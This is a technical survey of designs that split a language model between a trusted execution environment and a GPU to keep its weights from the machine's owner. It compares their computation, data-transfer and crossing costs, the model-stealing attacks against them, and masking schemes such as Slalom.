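# Splitting a language model between a trusted execution environment and a GPU: the cost in computation and data transfer

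## Why a model is split between an enclave and a GPU, and how the cost is counted

Splitting a language model between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a GPU is a way to run the model on a machine whose owner should not be able to copy it. A TEE, or enclave, is an area isolated by hardware so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read its code or data. Enclaves compute slowly, so split designs also use a GPU, which is faster, although whoever controls the machine can read everything in its memory. Some designs run a few whole layers of the model in the enclave and the rest, unprotected, on the GPU. Others disguise the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), have the GPU compute with the disguised copy, and have the enclave correct the results.

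Companies put proprietary models on hardware they do not control for practical reasons. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites businesses that will not send sensitive data to an outside provider, robots and vehicles that cannot depend on a remote server, and phones with chips fast enough to run a model locally. The model file, which may have cost millions of dollars to produce, is then stored on someone else's device. Encrypting the file protects the weights only until the model runs, because the processor needs them unencrypted to compute. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and that the others encrypt the file but leave the weights readable in memory.

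### The machine's owner as the attacker

Designers assume that the attacker is the machine's owner, or software with the owner's powers. This attacker controls the operating system, reads all memory outside the enclave, records all data that passes between the enclave and the GPU, and knows the model's architecture and the protection scheme. The attacker cannot reach anything inside the enclave. Designers usually also treat the enclave as perfectly secure and ignore side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or memory-access patterns. Researchers have carried out such attacks on real enclaves, so a split design is at best as secure as the hardware it runs on.

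Researchers differ more on what else the attacker has. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the company fine-tuned a public model (trained it further on private data), and that the attacker has the public original and can collect labelled examples amounting to at most about 1% of the training set. In *CoreGuard*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the attacker the full training set for the task. They reason that someone who steals a general-purpose model will want it for a task of their own and probably has plenty of data for that task.

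The attacker's goal is model stealing, which means building a working copy of the protected model from its exposed parts, its outputs, or both. The usual upper reference point for a defence is black-box protection, where the whole model runs in the enclave and the attacker sees only its outputs. Even then, an attacker can query the model and train an imitation on the answers. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as inaccurate and says it usually takes tens of thousands of queries, whereas an attacker who holds the weights needs hardly any.

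An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the gap between the two situations. They let an attacker fine-tune whatever was visible of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attacker's copy answered 53% of the test problems correctly when it started from unprotected weights, and 4% when it started from the architecture alone. The black-box level in this test differs slightly from the one Zhang and colleagues use, because Li and colleagues treat copying through legitimate queries as a separate problem and exclude it.

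Hiding the weights and hiding the user's data are different aims. On a phone, the attacker is the device's owner, who already knows the prompt, so only the weights need protection. On a rented server, the data may need protection instead, as when a hospital sends patient records to a model whose weights the server's operator already holds. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) addresses the second case. Its enclave adds noise to the user's data before the GPU handles it, but the GPU holds the weights in plain form, so Zhang and colleagues left Slalom out of their tests of weight protection. Most later designs aim to protect the weights, though several borrow Slalom's noise.

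### What fits in an enclave, and how fast it runs

Intel SGX isolates part of a single program. Arm TrustZone, the usual enclave on phones, divides the whole processor into a normal state and a secure state, with a small separate operating system for the secure one. Newer systems such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect an entire virtual machine. Ordinary software runs in them almost unchanged, but this requires trusting a full operating system inside the protected area. The memory available in all these systems differs by several orders of magnitude, according to the comparison by Saini and colleagues and the figures below.

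| Enclave | Protected memory | Main limit for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| SGX on older and consumer chips | about 128 MB | memory and speed |
| SGX on recent Xeon servers | up to 512 GB per processor | speed |
| TrustZone | typically 16–64 MB, fixed at start-up | memory and speed |
| TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA | many gigabytes | speed |

*A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) reports tests on an older SGX machine where enclaves could use 92 MB of the 128 MB of protected memory. When an enclave needs more, the machine must encrypt pages of memory, move them out and check them when they return. Evicting one page took 12,000 processor cycles on average. Much of the early work on split models assumed this hardware. Intel has since replaced the on-chip structure that kept the protected area small, and some Xeon processors now support 512 GB. It has also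 dropped SGX from its consumer Core chips, so on new machines SGX is a server technology.

TrustZone's protected memory is usually small because a controller on the chip can protect only eight regions, each of which must be physically contiguous. Contiguous memory is hard to find once a system has been running for a while, so manufacturers usually reserve a small region at start-up. Wang and colleagues instead enlarge the region on demand. An 8-bit Llama-3-8B and its working data need 8.4 GB, on devices that have at most 24 GB. A straightforward version of their approach added 11.6 seconds before the first token, partly to clear memory and partly to read and decrypt the weights. TrustZone also does not encrypt memory itself, so their threat model excludes attackers who physically probe the memory chips.

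Papers commonly put the slowdown from running everything inside the enclave at up to about 50 times. Zhang and colleagues take that number from Slalom, where it is based on a narrow set of tests. Tramèr and Boneh ran small image classifiers in an SGX enclave, on a single thread of a desktop processor, and compared them with an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. For one classifier, MobileNet, the enclave processed 16 images per second and the GPU 900.

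Most of that gap comes from the difference between a CPU and a GPU, and much less from the isolation itself. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models in enclaves on recent Xeon servers and compared them with runs on the same processors without protection. On one processor, the overhead was 5–6% with SGX and 6–11% with TDX. With the work spread over two processors, it rose to as much as 230% with SGX. These chips have built-in units for matrix arithmetic, which the enclaves could use.

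Small devices have no such help. On the Arm board that Wang and colleagues used, the CPU took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, reports an average slowdown of 112 times for running the whole model in the enclave, against 1.49 times for a split design. The figure of 50 is therefore better read as one measurement on one pair of chips. Splitting pays to the extent that the GPU outruns whatever processor hosts the enclave. (GPUs with a protected mode of their own, called confidential GPUs, change the comparison, and Zhou and colleagues place them outside their threat model.)

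### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. These vectors, called activations, pass through a series of transformer layers that all have the same structure. Llama-3-8B has 32 of them. Zhou and colleagues sort the work in a layer into three classes by whether it involves secret weights and how much arithmetic it takes.

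Linear layers multiply the activations by a matrix of learned weights. They hold nearly all of the model's weights and most of its arithmetic. In attention, the part of the layer where tokens draw information from one another, three of these matrices turn the activations X into queries, keys and values:

Q = XW_q, K = XW_k, V = XW_v

A fourth matrix, W_o, processes the result. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using two more matrices in the classic design and three in Llama. A Llama layer therefore has seven linear layers, and Llama-3-8B has 224 in its transformer stack.

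The model uses the queries Q, keys K and values V to compute the token-to-token products, softmax(QKᵀ / √(d/h)) V, where d is the width of the activations, h is the number of parallel attention heads, and softmax turns scores into proportions. This step contains no learned weights, so an attacker cannot steal any directly from it. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens.

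The remaining steps, such as normalisation and the activation function in the feed-forward block, are non-linear operations on single numbers or vectors and need little computation. Many designs keep them in the enclave because noise can't be subtracted from their outputs as it can from a linear layer's. If the enclave adds secret noise r to an input x, a linear layer returns (x + r)W = xW + rW, and the enclave can subtract rW to recover the answer. A non-linear function does not split into a sum like this, so the enclave has to remove the noise before applying it.

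### Counting the work

Each output of a linear layer is a sum with one term per input number, and each term takes one multiplication and one addition. The layer's operations are therefore

2 × tokens × input width × output width.

Input width times output width is the number of weights in the matrix. The seven matrices in one layer of Llama-3-8B hold 218 million weights, so a 128-token prompt takes 2 × 128 × 218 million, or 55.8 billion, operations per layer. All 32 layers take 1.79 trillion, and the final linear layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, adds 0.13 trillion. The total of 1.92 trillion matches the figure Li and colleagues report for the model, which suggests that they counted only linear layers. Leaving out the token-to-token products makes little difference for a prompt this short, since they would add under 0.5%. At 8,192 tokens they would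 add about 30%, and it would matter a great deal which chip computed them.

Li and colleagues compare split designs by three counts, measured for a 128-token prompt and one token of output. Enclave share (%FLOPs in their results) is the number of arithmetic operations done inside the enclave as a percentage of the number in the original model. Transfer volume is the data moved between enclave and GPU in one forward pass. For activations it equals tokens × width × bytes per number, so sending 128 tokens of width 4,096 in 32-bit format moves about 2 MB, and 16-bit format halves that. The third count is the number of crossings, which are one-way transfers between enclave and GPU, so a round trip is two crossings. Published tables often call crossings "rounds".

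Enclave share does not count some kinds of work. Shuffling the columns of a matrix into a secret order takes time but adds nothing to the count because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it is a memory copy with no arithmetic. The count also excludes operations that a designer moves to a preparation phase, such as computing rW in advance.

### From counts to delay

A simple model turns the three counts into time for one forward pass:

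delay = GPU work / GPU speed + enclave work / enclave speed + transfer volume / bandwidth + crossings × fixed cost per crossing

The GPU term covers the operations left outside the enclave, plus any that masking adds. It is normally small because the GPU is the faster chip.

The speed in the enclave term varies widely between machines. Saini and colleagues timed one multiplication by a feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B in an SGX enclave, using single-threaded code. Its 117 million operations per token took more than 70 milliseconds, a speed below 1.7 billion operations per second. Repeating it in all 32 layers would take over two seconds per token. Chrapek and colleagues, using many cores and matrix units, generated each token of a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 in under 200 milliseconds, which implies more than 70 billion operations per second. The same enclave share can therefore take tens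 of times longer on one machine than on another. Speed also drops sharply when the data don't fit in protected memory. Streaming that one matrix in 32-bit form through an older enclave with 92 MB of protected memory would mean evicting some 57,000 pages, which would take about a fifth of a second at 3.4 GHz before any arithmetic.

Transfer volume divided by bandwidth gives the time spent copying. Each crossing also takes a fixed amount of time, however small the message. On SGX, the processor must switch modes and discard its cached address translations, then verify them again when the enclave resumes. Kumar and colleagues cite about 17,000 cycles for a call into an enclave, and *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (2023) gives up to 14,000 for a call out of one and back, so a round trip takes four or five microseconds at 3.4 GHz. Processor updates have made crossings slower. *Speeding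 up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications* (2021) reports that they made an ordinary enclave call take 111% longer when the data were already in the cache. Switchless calls avoid the mode change by having a thread inside the enclave leave a request in shared memory, where a waiting thread outside picks it up. In the same tests, these calls were about 20 times faster.

A small enclave share does not guarantee a quick answer, although designers often quote it as a stand-in for delay. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that put only the privately trained adapters (small sets of added weights) in the enclave but still have excessive communication delay. The formula also assumes that the two chips take turns, so a system that overlaps copying with computing can take less time than the sum.

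### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model answers in two phases that need very different amounts of computation and data transfer. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, then decode produces one token at a time. To avoid recomputing the prompt for each new token, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache and computes them only for the new token. The time to produce a full answer is one prefill pass plus one decode pass for each token after the first.

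In decode, the token count in the linear-layer formula falls to one, so operations and transfer volume shrink in proportion. The number of crossings per pass stays the same, because each pass still goes through every layer. The fast chip's advantage can also shrink. On the board in *TZ-LLM*, the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for matrix arithmetic, ran prefill 12.5 times faster than the CPU but decode only 1.3 times faster. Each decode step must read all the weights from memory to produce one token, and both chips share that memory.

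The key-value cache also takes up memory. For Llama-3-8B it needs about 131 KB per token in 16-bit format, so the cache for a thousand tokens exceeds the entire protected memory of an older SGX chip. Storing it outside the enclave saves that space but lets the attacker read it, and *TZ-LLM* counts the cache among the data that could help a thief.

A calculation by Li and colleagues shows why prefill and decode need to be counted separately. They consider a design that sends the input and output of every linear layer in Llama-3-8B across the boundary. The model's 224 linear layers require 448 crossings, averaging 3 MB each for a 128-token prompt, or about 1.3 GB in total. At 1 GB per second, which they take as typical of TrustZone, copying alone takes 1.3 seconds. They conclude that a 100-token answer would need several hundred seconds. Their figures give 130 seconds, and even that holds only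 if the model reprocesses a full prompt for each token. With a KV cache, each decode step moves about 10 MB in some 10 milliseconds, so a 100-token answer needs roughly 2.3 seconds of copying, including prefill. Every step also repeats the 448 crossings, which add about one millisecond at SGX's round-trip time. That is negligible beside the 1.3 seconds of prefill copying but about a tenth of the copying time in decode.

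## Running whole layers in the enclave: Serdab, DarkneTZ, SOTER and DTE

The most direct way to divide a model is by layers, running some entirely in the enclave and the others in plaintext on the GPU. Computation moves between the enclave and the GPU at each split.

This design leaves the model's answers unchanged because every layer uses its original weights. It doesn't require preparing and storing secret noise in advance, or converting the activations to whole numbers so that the noise cancels exactly. Any kind of layer can run on either chip, including attention, whose token-to-token products are hard to hide from a GPU. If the model is cut at only one point, very little data moves between the chips. The security argument is that a thief gets only part of the model, and a model with missing layers produces nonsense.

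### Operations, crossings and memory

Suppose a model has L layers that each take F operations, and the enclave runs k of them. If the work outside the layers is small, the enclave share is

kF / LF = k / L.

Each of Llama-3-8B's 32 transformer layers takes 55.8 billion of the 1.92 trillion operations for a 128-token prompt, or 2.9%. That is slightly less than 1/32 because the total also includes the final scoring layer.

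The number of crossings depends on how the k enclave layers are arranged. If they are consecutive, activations enter the enclave once and leave once, which makes two crossings and a transfer volume of at most 2nwb, where n is the number of tokens, w the width of the activations and b the bytes per number. The volume is smaller when the block is at the start or end of the model, because one crossing then carries only the prompt or the output. If no two of the k layers are adjacent, each needs its own entry and exit, which makes 2k crossings and a volume of 2knwb. Six separated layers of Llama-3-8B require the same arithmetic in the enclave as six consecutive ones, but twelve crossings instead of two. A random choice of k layers from a model with L layers forms k(L − k + 1)/L unbroken runs on average. Each run needs two crossings, so six layers out of 32 need about ten.

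Two crossings per pass are cheap, so the cost of a contiguous split lies almost entirely in the enclave's arithmetic. If the enclave computes R times more slowly than the GPU, the computing time relative to a GPU-only run is

(1 − k/L) + R × k/L.

Zhang and colleagues assume that R is about 30. At that ratio, running one of 32 layers in the enclave nearly doubles the computing time, and running half of them there multiplies it by 15.5.

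Memory is another limit. At one byte per weight, one layer of Llama-3-8B takes 218 MB, more than TrustZone usually reserves or an older SGX enclave can use. The enclave must also hold its layers' keys and values, which take about 4 KB per token for each layer. If the keys K = XW_k were in ordinary memory, an attacker who also saw the layer's input X could solve for the secret matrix W_k.

### Serdab: protecting a video stream

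Later papers group these designs together, but the designs began with different aims. Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020) designed *Serdab* to hide home-camera video from the company whose servers analyse it. They did not try to hide the weights of layers that run on a GPU.

As a picture passes through an image classifier, the activations form smaller and smaller grids that look less and less like the original. Elgamal and Nahrstedt therefore allow a layer to run on an untrusted chip once its input no longer resembles the picture. To find the threshold, they displayed activations from five networks as images and asked ten people to name the object in each. Everyone succeeded when the images were larger than 110 × 110 pixels, and accuracy fell sharply between 12 × 12 and 18 × 18. They set the threshold at 20 × 20.

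That rule can keep most of the work in the enclave. The classifiers GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet spend about 80% of their running time before the activations shrink that far, while AlexNet and ResNet spend less than half. When most of the work stays in the enclave and frames arrive continuously, the GPU sits idle while frames queue for the enclave.

Serdab therefore adds a second enclave on another machine. The first enclave encrypts its activations, sends them over the network, and starts on the next frame while the second enclave finishes the previous one. For a long stream of n frames, the total time is roughly n times that of the slowest stage. Because the link is encrypted, the model can be split between the two enclaves at any layer, so the work divides almost evenly. A planning program compares the possible splits across the available chips and picks the fastest one that meets the image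 threshold.

Elgamal and Nahrstedt tested this on two desktop computers, each with SGX and a GPU, using 10,800 video frames and a slow 30-megabit link. Compared with running the whole network in one enclave, adding a GPU sped up processing by 1.15 to 1.5 times for GoogLeNet, MobileNet and SqueezeNet, and by 2.5 to 3.1 times for AlexNet and ResNet. With two enclaves and no GPU, the speedup was 1.8 to 1.95 times for the first three networks and 2.2 to 2.3 times for the other two. With two enclaves and a GPU, it was 3.2 to 4.7 times. The largest speedup was for AlexNet, where each enclave did 19% of the processing. This is close to the limit of 5.3 times (1/0.19) for a pipeline whose slowest stage takes 19% of the time.

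These throughput gains are measured against an enclave working alone, so they don't show how much slower the system is than an unprotected GPU. A language model writing one answer cannot use the pipeline, because each token depends on the one before it and the second enclave would have to wait for the first. A server could still use the pipeline by overlapping requests from many users, which a phone with one user could not do.

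### DarkneTZ: hiding the end of the network

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) treats the device's owner as the attacker, as most later designs do. It is designed to protect against membership inference, an attack that works out whether a record was in a model's training data. Earlier research had found that the last layers of a network reveal the most about individual training examples, so *DarkneTZ* runs those layers in TrustZone. The ordinary side of the processor computes layers 1 to l and leaves the activations in shared memory. The secure side decrypts its layers, finishes the computation and returns a normalised result.

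DarkneTZ ran on a development board comparable to a phone, with 16 MB of secure memory. Protecting only the last layer added about 3% to the CPU time of inference and left the attacker no better than guessing at identifying training examples. Six larger networks, whose later layers could exceed the secure memory, were tested only with the last layer protected, and their CPU time rose by less than 2%.

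Neither figure measures the overhead of hiding weights. Mo and colleagues define the last layer as the softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, and the cost function, which measures errors. These contain no learned weights, so the 3% is the overhead of hiding the model's confidence scores. Their baseline was the same CPU in its normal state, with no GPU, so the measurement leaves out the speed gap between CPU and GPU that makes splitting slow elsewhere.

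Filling the secure memory with as many layers as it could hold raised the CPU time of inference by up to ten times. The 10% overhead in the paper's abstract refers to training. Mo and colleagues attribute most of this increase in inference time to start-up work, such as loading the secure program and allocating its memory. Later runs that reused the loaded model added no further CPU time, so an app could avoid much of the increase by loading its protected layers in advance.

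### SOTER and DTE

Of the three published designs, SOTER is the only one that its designers built to keep weights from a thief. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *SOTER*, consider a model on someone else's edge device, where the owner of the model wants the weights to stay secret and the answers to be correct. A random selection of layers runs in the enclave. The GPU gets the others in a disguised form, with each layer's weights W multiplied by a secret number λ. Because

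x(λW) = λ(xW),

the enclave recovers the true result by dividing by λ. Factors also combine across consecutive linear steps, since (xλ₁W₁)λ₂W₂ = λ₁λ₂(xW₁W₂), so one division can undo several of them. To catch a GPU that returns false results, the enclave mixes in hidden test computations, a check that Saini and colleagues later bypassed.

In *SOTER*'s experiments, six widely used models of three types ran about as fast as under earlier partition designs and were as accurate as without protection. The disguise is weak because multiplying a whole layer by one number leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged. The attacker lacks only that number for each layer, and someone who has the public model the owner started from can estimate it by comparing the two sets of weights.

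DTE is a baseline that Li, Luo and colleagues made for their own method in *CoreGuard*, not a published system, and they don't spell out the abbreviation. It runs the later transformer layers in the enclave. In their tests on language models, these layers were the second half of the model and accounted for 36% to 48% of the operations. CoreGuard disguises the weights of the same layers and leaves them on the GPU, so DTE shows the overhead of protecting those weights with the enclave alone.

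Later comparisons had to apply all these methods to models they weren't designed for, and simplified each method to a rule about which layers run inside the enclave.

| Method | Original aim | Zhang and colleagues, image networks | Li, Luo and colleagues, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serdab | Hide the user's video | First four layers in the enclave | First transformer layer in the enclave |
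| DarkneTZ | Hide who was in the training data | Last classification layer | Last transformer layer |
| SOTER | Hide weights and check results | Random 20% of layers, the rest scaled | Random 20% of layers |
| DTE | Reference point for CoreGuard | Not tested | Later half of the transformer layers |

The simplified Serdab has no second enclave, no pipeline and no image threshold, so a finding that "Serdab" fails to stop model stealing applies only to hiding the first few layers. Similarly, a finding about "DarkneTZ" applies only to hiding the last layer. The SOTER comparison is closer to that system's original purpose, and it uses the 20% share that Shen and colleagues recommend.

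Selecting individual layers rather than a contiguous block also increases the number of crossings in SOTER. Li, Luo and colleagues count 90 on Llama-3-8B, two for each of the 45 linear layers in the enclave (20% of the model's 224). A contiguous block with the same enclave share would need two. Their count excludes returning scaled results to the enclave, so it is probably a minimum.

### Stealing the missing layers

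Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on the thief having access to the public model that the owner fine-tuned. They attacked five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19). Each had been fine-tuned from public pre-trained weights on one of four photo datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories.

The attacker works out the victim's architecture and downloads a public model of the same or an equivalent design. He copies the exposed layers from the GPU into it, so his copy has public weights only for the layers hidden in the enclave. He then queries the protected model, using inputs that amount to less than 1% of its training data, and trains his copy on the answers, which are labels without confidence scores. For the black-box level, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack without the copied layers.

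For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, for example, the thief's copy reached 15% accuracy at the black-box level, 82% with no protection, 70% against the DarkneTZ rule, 78% against Serdab's and 79% against SOTER's. The main paper averages such results over three of the networks, and *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, averages them over all five.

| Protection | Stealing accuracy relative to black-box level, three networks | Same, five networks | Enclave share needed to reach black-box level, three networks | Same, five networks |
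|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers (DarkneTZ) | 3.92× | 4.27× | 82.13% | 82.73% |
| First layers (Serdab) | 4.03× | 4.10× | 94.88% | 93.50% |
| Random layers (SOTER) | 3.76× | 4.20× | 95.42% | 97.02% |
| None | 4.28× | 4.57× | – | – |

Against the recommended settings, the attacker did almost as well as with the whole model unprotected. This comparison matters more than the exact multiples, which are averages of ratios and are large where the black-box attacker did badly. On a collection of face photographs, the black-box attacker already reached about 45–49%, so no ratio there could go much above two. A larger query budget would also help the black-box attacker and shrink the multiples.

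Some settings protected a particular model. With 20% of AlexNet's layers hidden, the copy reached 38% on one image collection, against 77% without protection. Hiding the first layers of ResNet34 held the copy to 31% on CIFAR-10, against 91%. But the same rule failed on another model or data set, and there is no way to tell from the model whether a rule will work.

Zhang and colleagues then raised the hidden share step by step until the thief's accuracy dropped to the black-box level. The last two columns of the table give the averages, but most individual cases required hiding the entire model. This happened in 8 of 12 cases when hiding began with the last layers, in 11 when it began with the first layers, and in 10 when layers were chosen at random. For AlexNet, hiding 39% of the operations was enough on two image datasets, but the other two required hiding the whole network. A designer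 would have to run the attack on every new model to find the right share, and would usually find that nothing could be offloaded. If the enclave is 30 times slower than the GPU, running 82% of the operations in it makes the model about 25 times slower than on the GPU alone.

Their explanation is that designers split the model after training it. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the network, so every exposed layer reveals part of the fine-tuning the company paid for. The hidden layers remain close to their public versions, so an attacker can start from those and train them to match with a few queries.

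DarkneTZ's approach works better against membership inference, the attack Mo and colleagues had in mind, which required far less hiding than model stealing did. Placing the last layers in the enclave reduced the attack to guessing at an average share of 17%, compared with 68% for the first layers and 42% for random ones. As they had argued, protecting training data required the smallest share at the end of the network. With only the classification layer inside, however, the attack succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

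A plain split also gives the attacker the activations at the cut. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the enclave holds a single linear layer and the attacker can read its input and output on the GPU. With enough of these pairs, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations for the weights. For a layer of Llama-3-8B with 4,096-wide inputs, that takes 4,096 independent token vectors, which 32 prompts of 128 tokens could supply. When the enclave holds a longer block with non-linear steps, the attacker can no longer easily solve for the weights but can still use the pairs to train a substitute. An attacker who controls the GPU can also alter the activations slightly and observe how the enclave's output changes. A designer could encrypt the activations or check the GPU's work, but the known methods for both apply to linear layers, and a long stretch of ordinary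 layers on the GPU also contains non-linear steps.

All the victims were fine-tuned versions of models the attacker could download, so these results may not extend to a model that a company trained from scratch without publishing anything similar. The attacker would have to train the hidden layers from random weights or a poorer substitute, and hiding one layer might then protect the model better. Li, Luo and colleagues tested something close to this on language models. The rules that hide a single layer still let the attacker reach about eight times the black-box level, while DTE, with half the model in the enclave, kept the attacker close to the black-box level.

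### Training the private part separately: TEESlice

TEESlice, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, splits the model before training it on private data, which may avoid the problems of splitting it afterwards. It freezes a public pre-trained network, the backbone, then attaches small extra layers, or slices, and trains only those on the private data. The GPU can hold the backbone's linear layers unencrypted because anyone can download them. Everything trained on the private data stays in the enclave.

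The slices have to be small enough for the enclave without costing too much accuracy. TEESlice starts with too many of them and removes the ones that matter least:

1. A slice connects two backbone layers that lie fewer than three layers apart. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.
2. During training, a learned number multiplies the output of each slice. If that number shrinks towards zero, the slice has little influence on the result. The training objective also penalises complexity, which pushes unneeded slices in that direction.
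3. After this first stage, the designer removes every slice whose number is below 0.05.
4. Pruning then continues in rounds. If accuracy is within 1% of that of the ordinary fine-tuned model, the designer saves the current version, drops a few more of the weakest slices and retrains. If accuracy is lower, training continues without removing anything.

An earlier design, eNNclave, also combined a public backbone with private layers, but kept only the last layers private. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues it lost 34% of its accuracy on average. TEESlice places its slices along the whole depth of the network, and its average loss was 0.34%, leaving out AlexNet, for which accuracy mostly rose. Some losses were larger. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, which is more than the 1% the pruning rule was supposed to allow.

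The attacker's copy reached 1.23 times the black-box level on the three main networks, and membership inference did no better than guessing. With query budgets between 50 and 30,000 images, the researchers found no significant difference between attacks on TEESlice and attacks on a model wholly inside the enclave. The enclave share averaged 4.95%, or 3.44% over all five networks, compared with 82% or more for the whole-layer splits.

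That average combines very different cases. The enclave's share ranged from 7% to 12% for the small AlexNet and from 0.3% to 0.6% for the much larger VGG16. TEESlice used a ResNet18 backbone whichever network it was replacing, so the shares most likely differ because they divide similar amounts of enclave work by the operation counts of very different original networks.

On a desktop with SGX and a GTX 1080 graphics card, TEESlice processed images 18 times faster on average than the enclave alone. The gain reached 47 times for VGG16, but that figure compares a TEESlice network built on ResNet18 with the slower VGG16. Comparing ResNet18 with itself is fairer. The enclave alone processed 7.7 images per second, TEESlice 47 to 65 depending on the data, and the unprotected GPU 289. TEESlice was therefore between six and nine times faster than full protection and four to six times slower than no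 protection. It exceeded the 30 images per second that the researchers set as the threshold for real-time use.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the slices took 40% of the running time, data transfer 36%, and the backbone's non-linear steps, which also run in the enclave, another 21%. The GPU was busy for less than 3%. When they ran the backbone on the unprotected part of the same CPU instead of the GPU, the average speedup over the enclave alone was still 18 times, compared with 23 times with the GPU. The unprotected GPU was 6.6 times as fast as the unprotected CPU, but the extra data transfers to the GPU cancelled most of that advantage.

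TEESlice loses the main advantage of whole-layer splits, which is that they need few crossings between the enclave and the GPU. Activations have to return to the enclave for every non-linear step. The enclave also has to mask the activations it sends out, because an attacker who saw a slice's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. It masks them with a one-time pad, which is noise that it never reuses. This requires 8-bit integer arithmetic and advance preparation, which a plain split avoids.

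### From image networks to language models

Zhang and colleagues ran one test on text, using BART, a 2019 language model, on three tasks that ask for a label, such as whether a film review is positive. The thief's copy averaged 81% without protection, 56% at the black-box level and 55% against TEESlice. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the enclave operations of full protection. BART is far smaller than Llama-3-8B, and labelling a sentence takes a single pass with no decode phase, so the test does not show how fast a protected chatbot would be.

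For larger models, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the slices with LoRA adapters, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources. LoRA leaves a large d × d matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, where r is small. The large matrix takes 2d² operations per token and the adapter takes 4dr, which is 2r/d times as many. The team removed the adapters with the smallest weights, because the multipliers that guided pruning in the image networks were hard to train in a transformer.

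The paper describes the experiment as a test on large language models, but the four models were vision transformers, which classify images. With r = 4, the adapters that survived pruning averaged 0.089% of the original operations, with almost no change in accuracy. A share this small is expected, because with adapters on two of the matrices in each layer and d = 768, the share before pruning would be r/(3d), or about 0.17%.

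That percentage counts only the adapters. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations, and a one-time pad does not work well there. If the enclave adds noise R to the queries Q and noise S to the keys K, the GPU computes

(Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QSᵀ + RKᵀ + RSᵀ.

The enclave can prepare only the last term in advance, and removing the two middle terms takes as much work as computing QKᵀ itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose training the model to use a simpler form of attention, with learned weights in place of these products, wherever that does little harm. Their 0.089% figure leaves out the attention step, and they timed only the image-network version of TEESlice, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a protected language model would take to answer.

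Data transfer makes it hard in practice to shield adapters throughout a model. An adapter in the enclave needs the input of the matrix it modifies, and its result has to be combined with the GPU's output, so data must cross between the enclave and the GPU at every layer. AegisGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by keeping only selected adapters in the enclave and leaving the others on the GPU. But the adapters on the GPU have also learned from the private data, so AegisGuard depends on judging which private weights are safe to expose. TEESlice had avoided that judgement, though in AegisGuard it covers a much smaller set of weights.

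Li, Luo and colleagues raise a different objection to the whole approach. Shielding only the adapters leaves the base model exposed, and most of a large language model's general ability lies in the base. A thief who wants that ability for his own task does not need the owner's adapters. In the researchers' tests, the thief did as well against adapter-only protection as against no protection.

That result follows from using open models as stand-ins for proprietary ones, which places nearly everything worth stealing in the base model by assumption. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on its own records loses nothing when the GPU holds the public Llama weights in plain form, so TEESlice protects the right part of its model. A company that trained its own base model has no public backbone to put on the GPU. To protect the model, it can run about half of it in the enclave, as DTE does, or give the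 GPU weights disguised by something harder to undo than a single scale factor.

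## Masking the weights of every linear layer: Slalom, ShadowNet and later schemes

A designer can also disguise the weights of every linear layer and send all of them to the GPU. In principle, this removes both problems of whole-layer splits, because no fine-tuned layers are exposed for a thief to copy and the enclave never has to run a whole layer at its slower speed. The designer also needs no public backbone and doesn't have to judge which layers matter most.

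The enclave does little computation because its work grows with the number of activations, not the number of weights. Multiplying one token's activations by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama-3-8B takes 33.6 million operations. Adding noise to the 4,096 inputs and removing it from the 4,096 outputs takes 8,192, or about 0.02% as many. The enclave also runs the non-linear steps, which took about 1.5% of the computation when Tramèr and Boneh ran the image classifier VGG16 on one CPU thread.

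### Slalom: mask, compute, restore

The basic procedure comes from Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh built for a server that runs a model on a customer's data. For a linear layer with input x and weight matrix W, it has three steps:

1. Mask: the enclave adds a one-time pad r, a list of random numbers as long as x, and sends x + r to the GPU.
2. Compute: the GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + rW.
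3. Restore: the enclave subtracts rW, which it computed before the input arrived, and keeps xW.

Suppose x = (3, 5), the matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so 104 becomes 3. The true output is xW = (3×2 + 5×4, 3×1 + 5×3) = (26, 18). With the pad r = (60, 99), the GPU receives x + r = (63, 3) and returns (x + r)W = (37, 72). The enclave subtracts rW = (11, 54), which it computed beforehand, and gets (26, 18).

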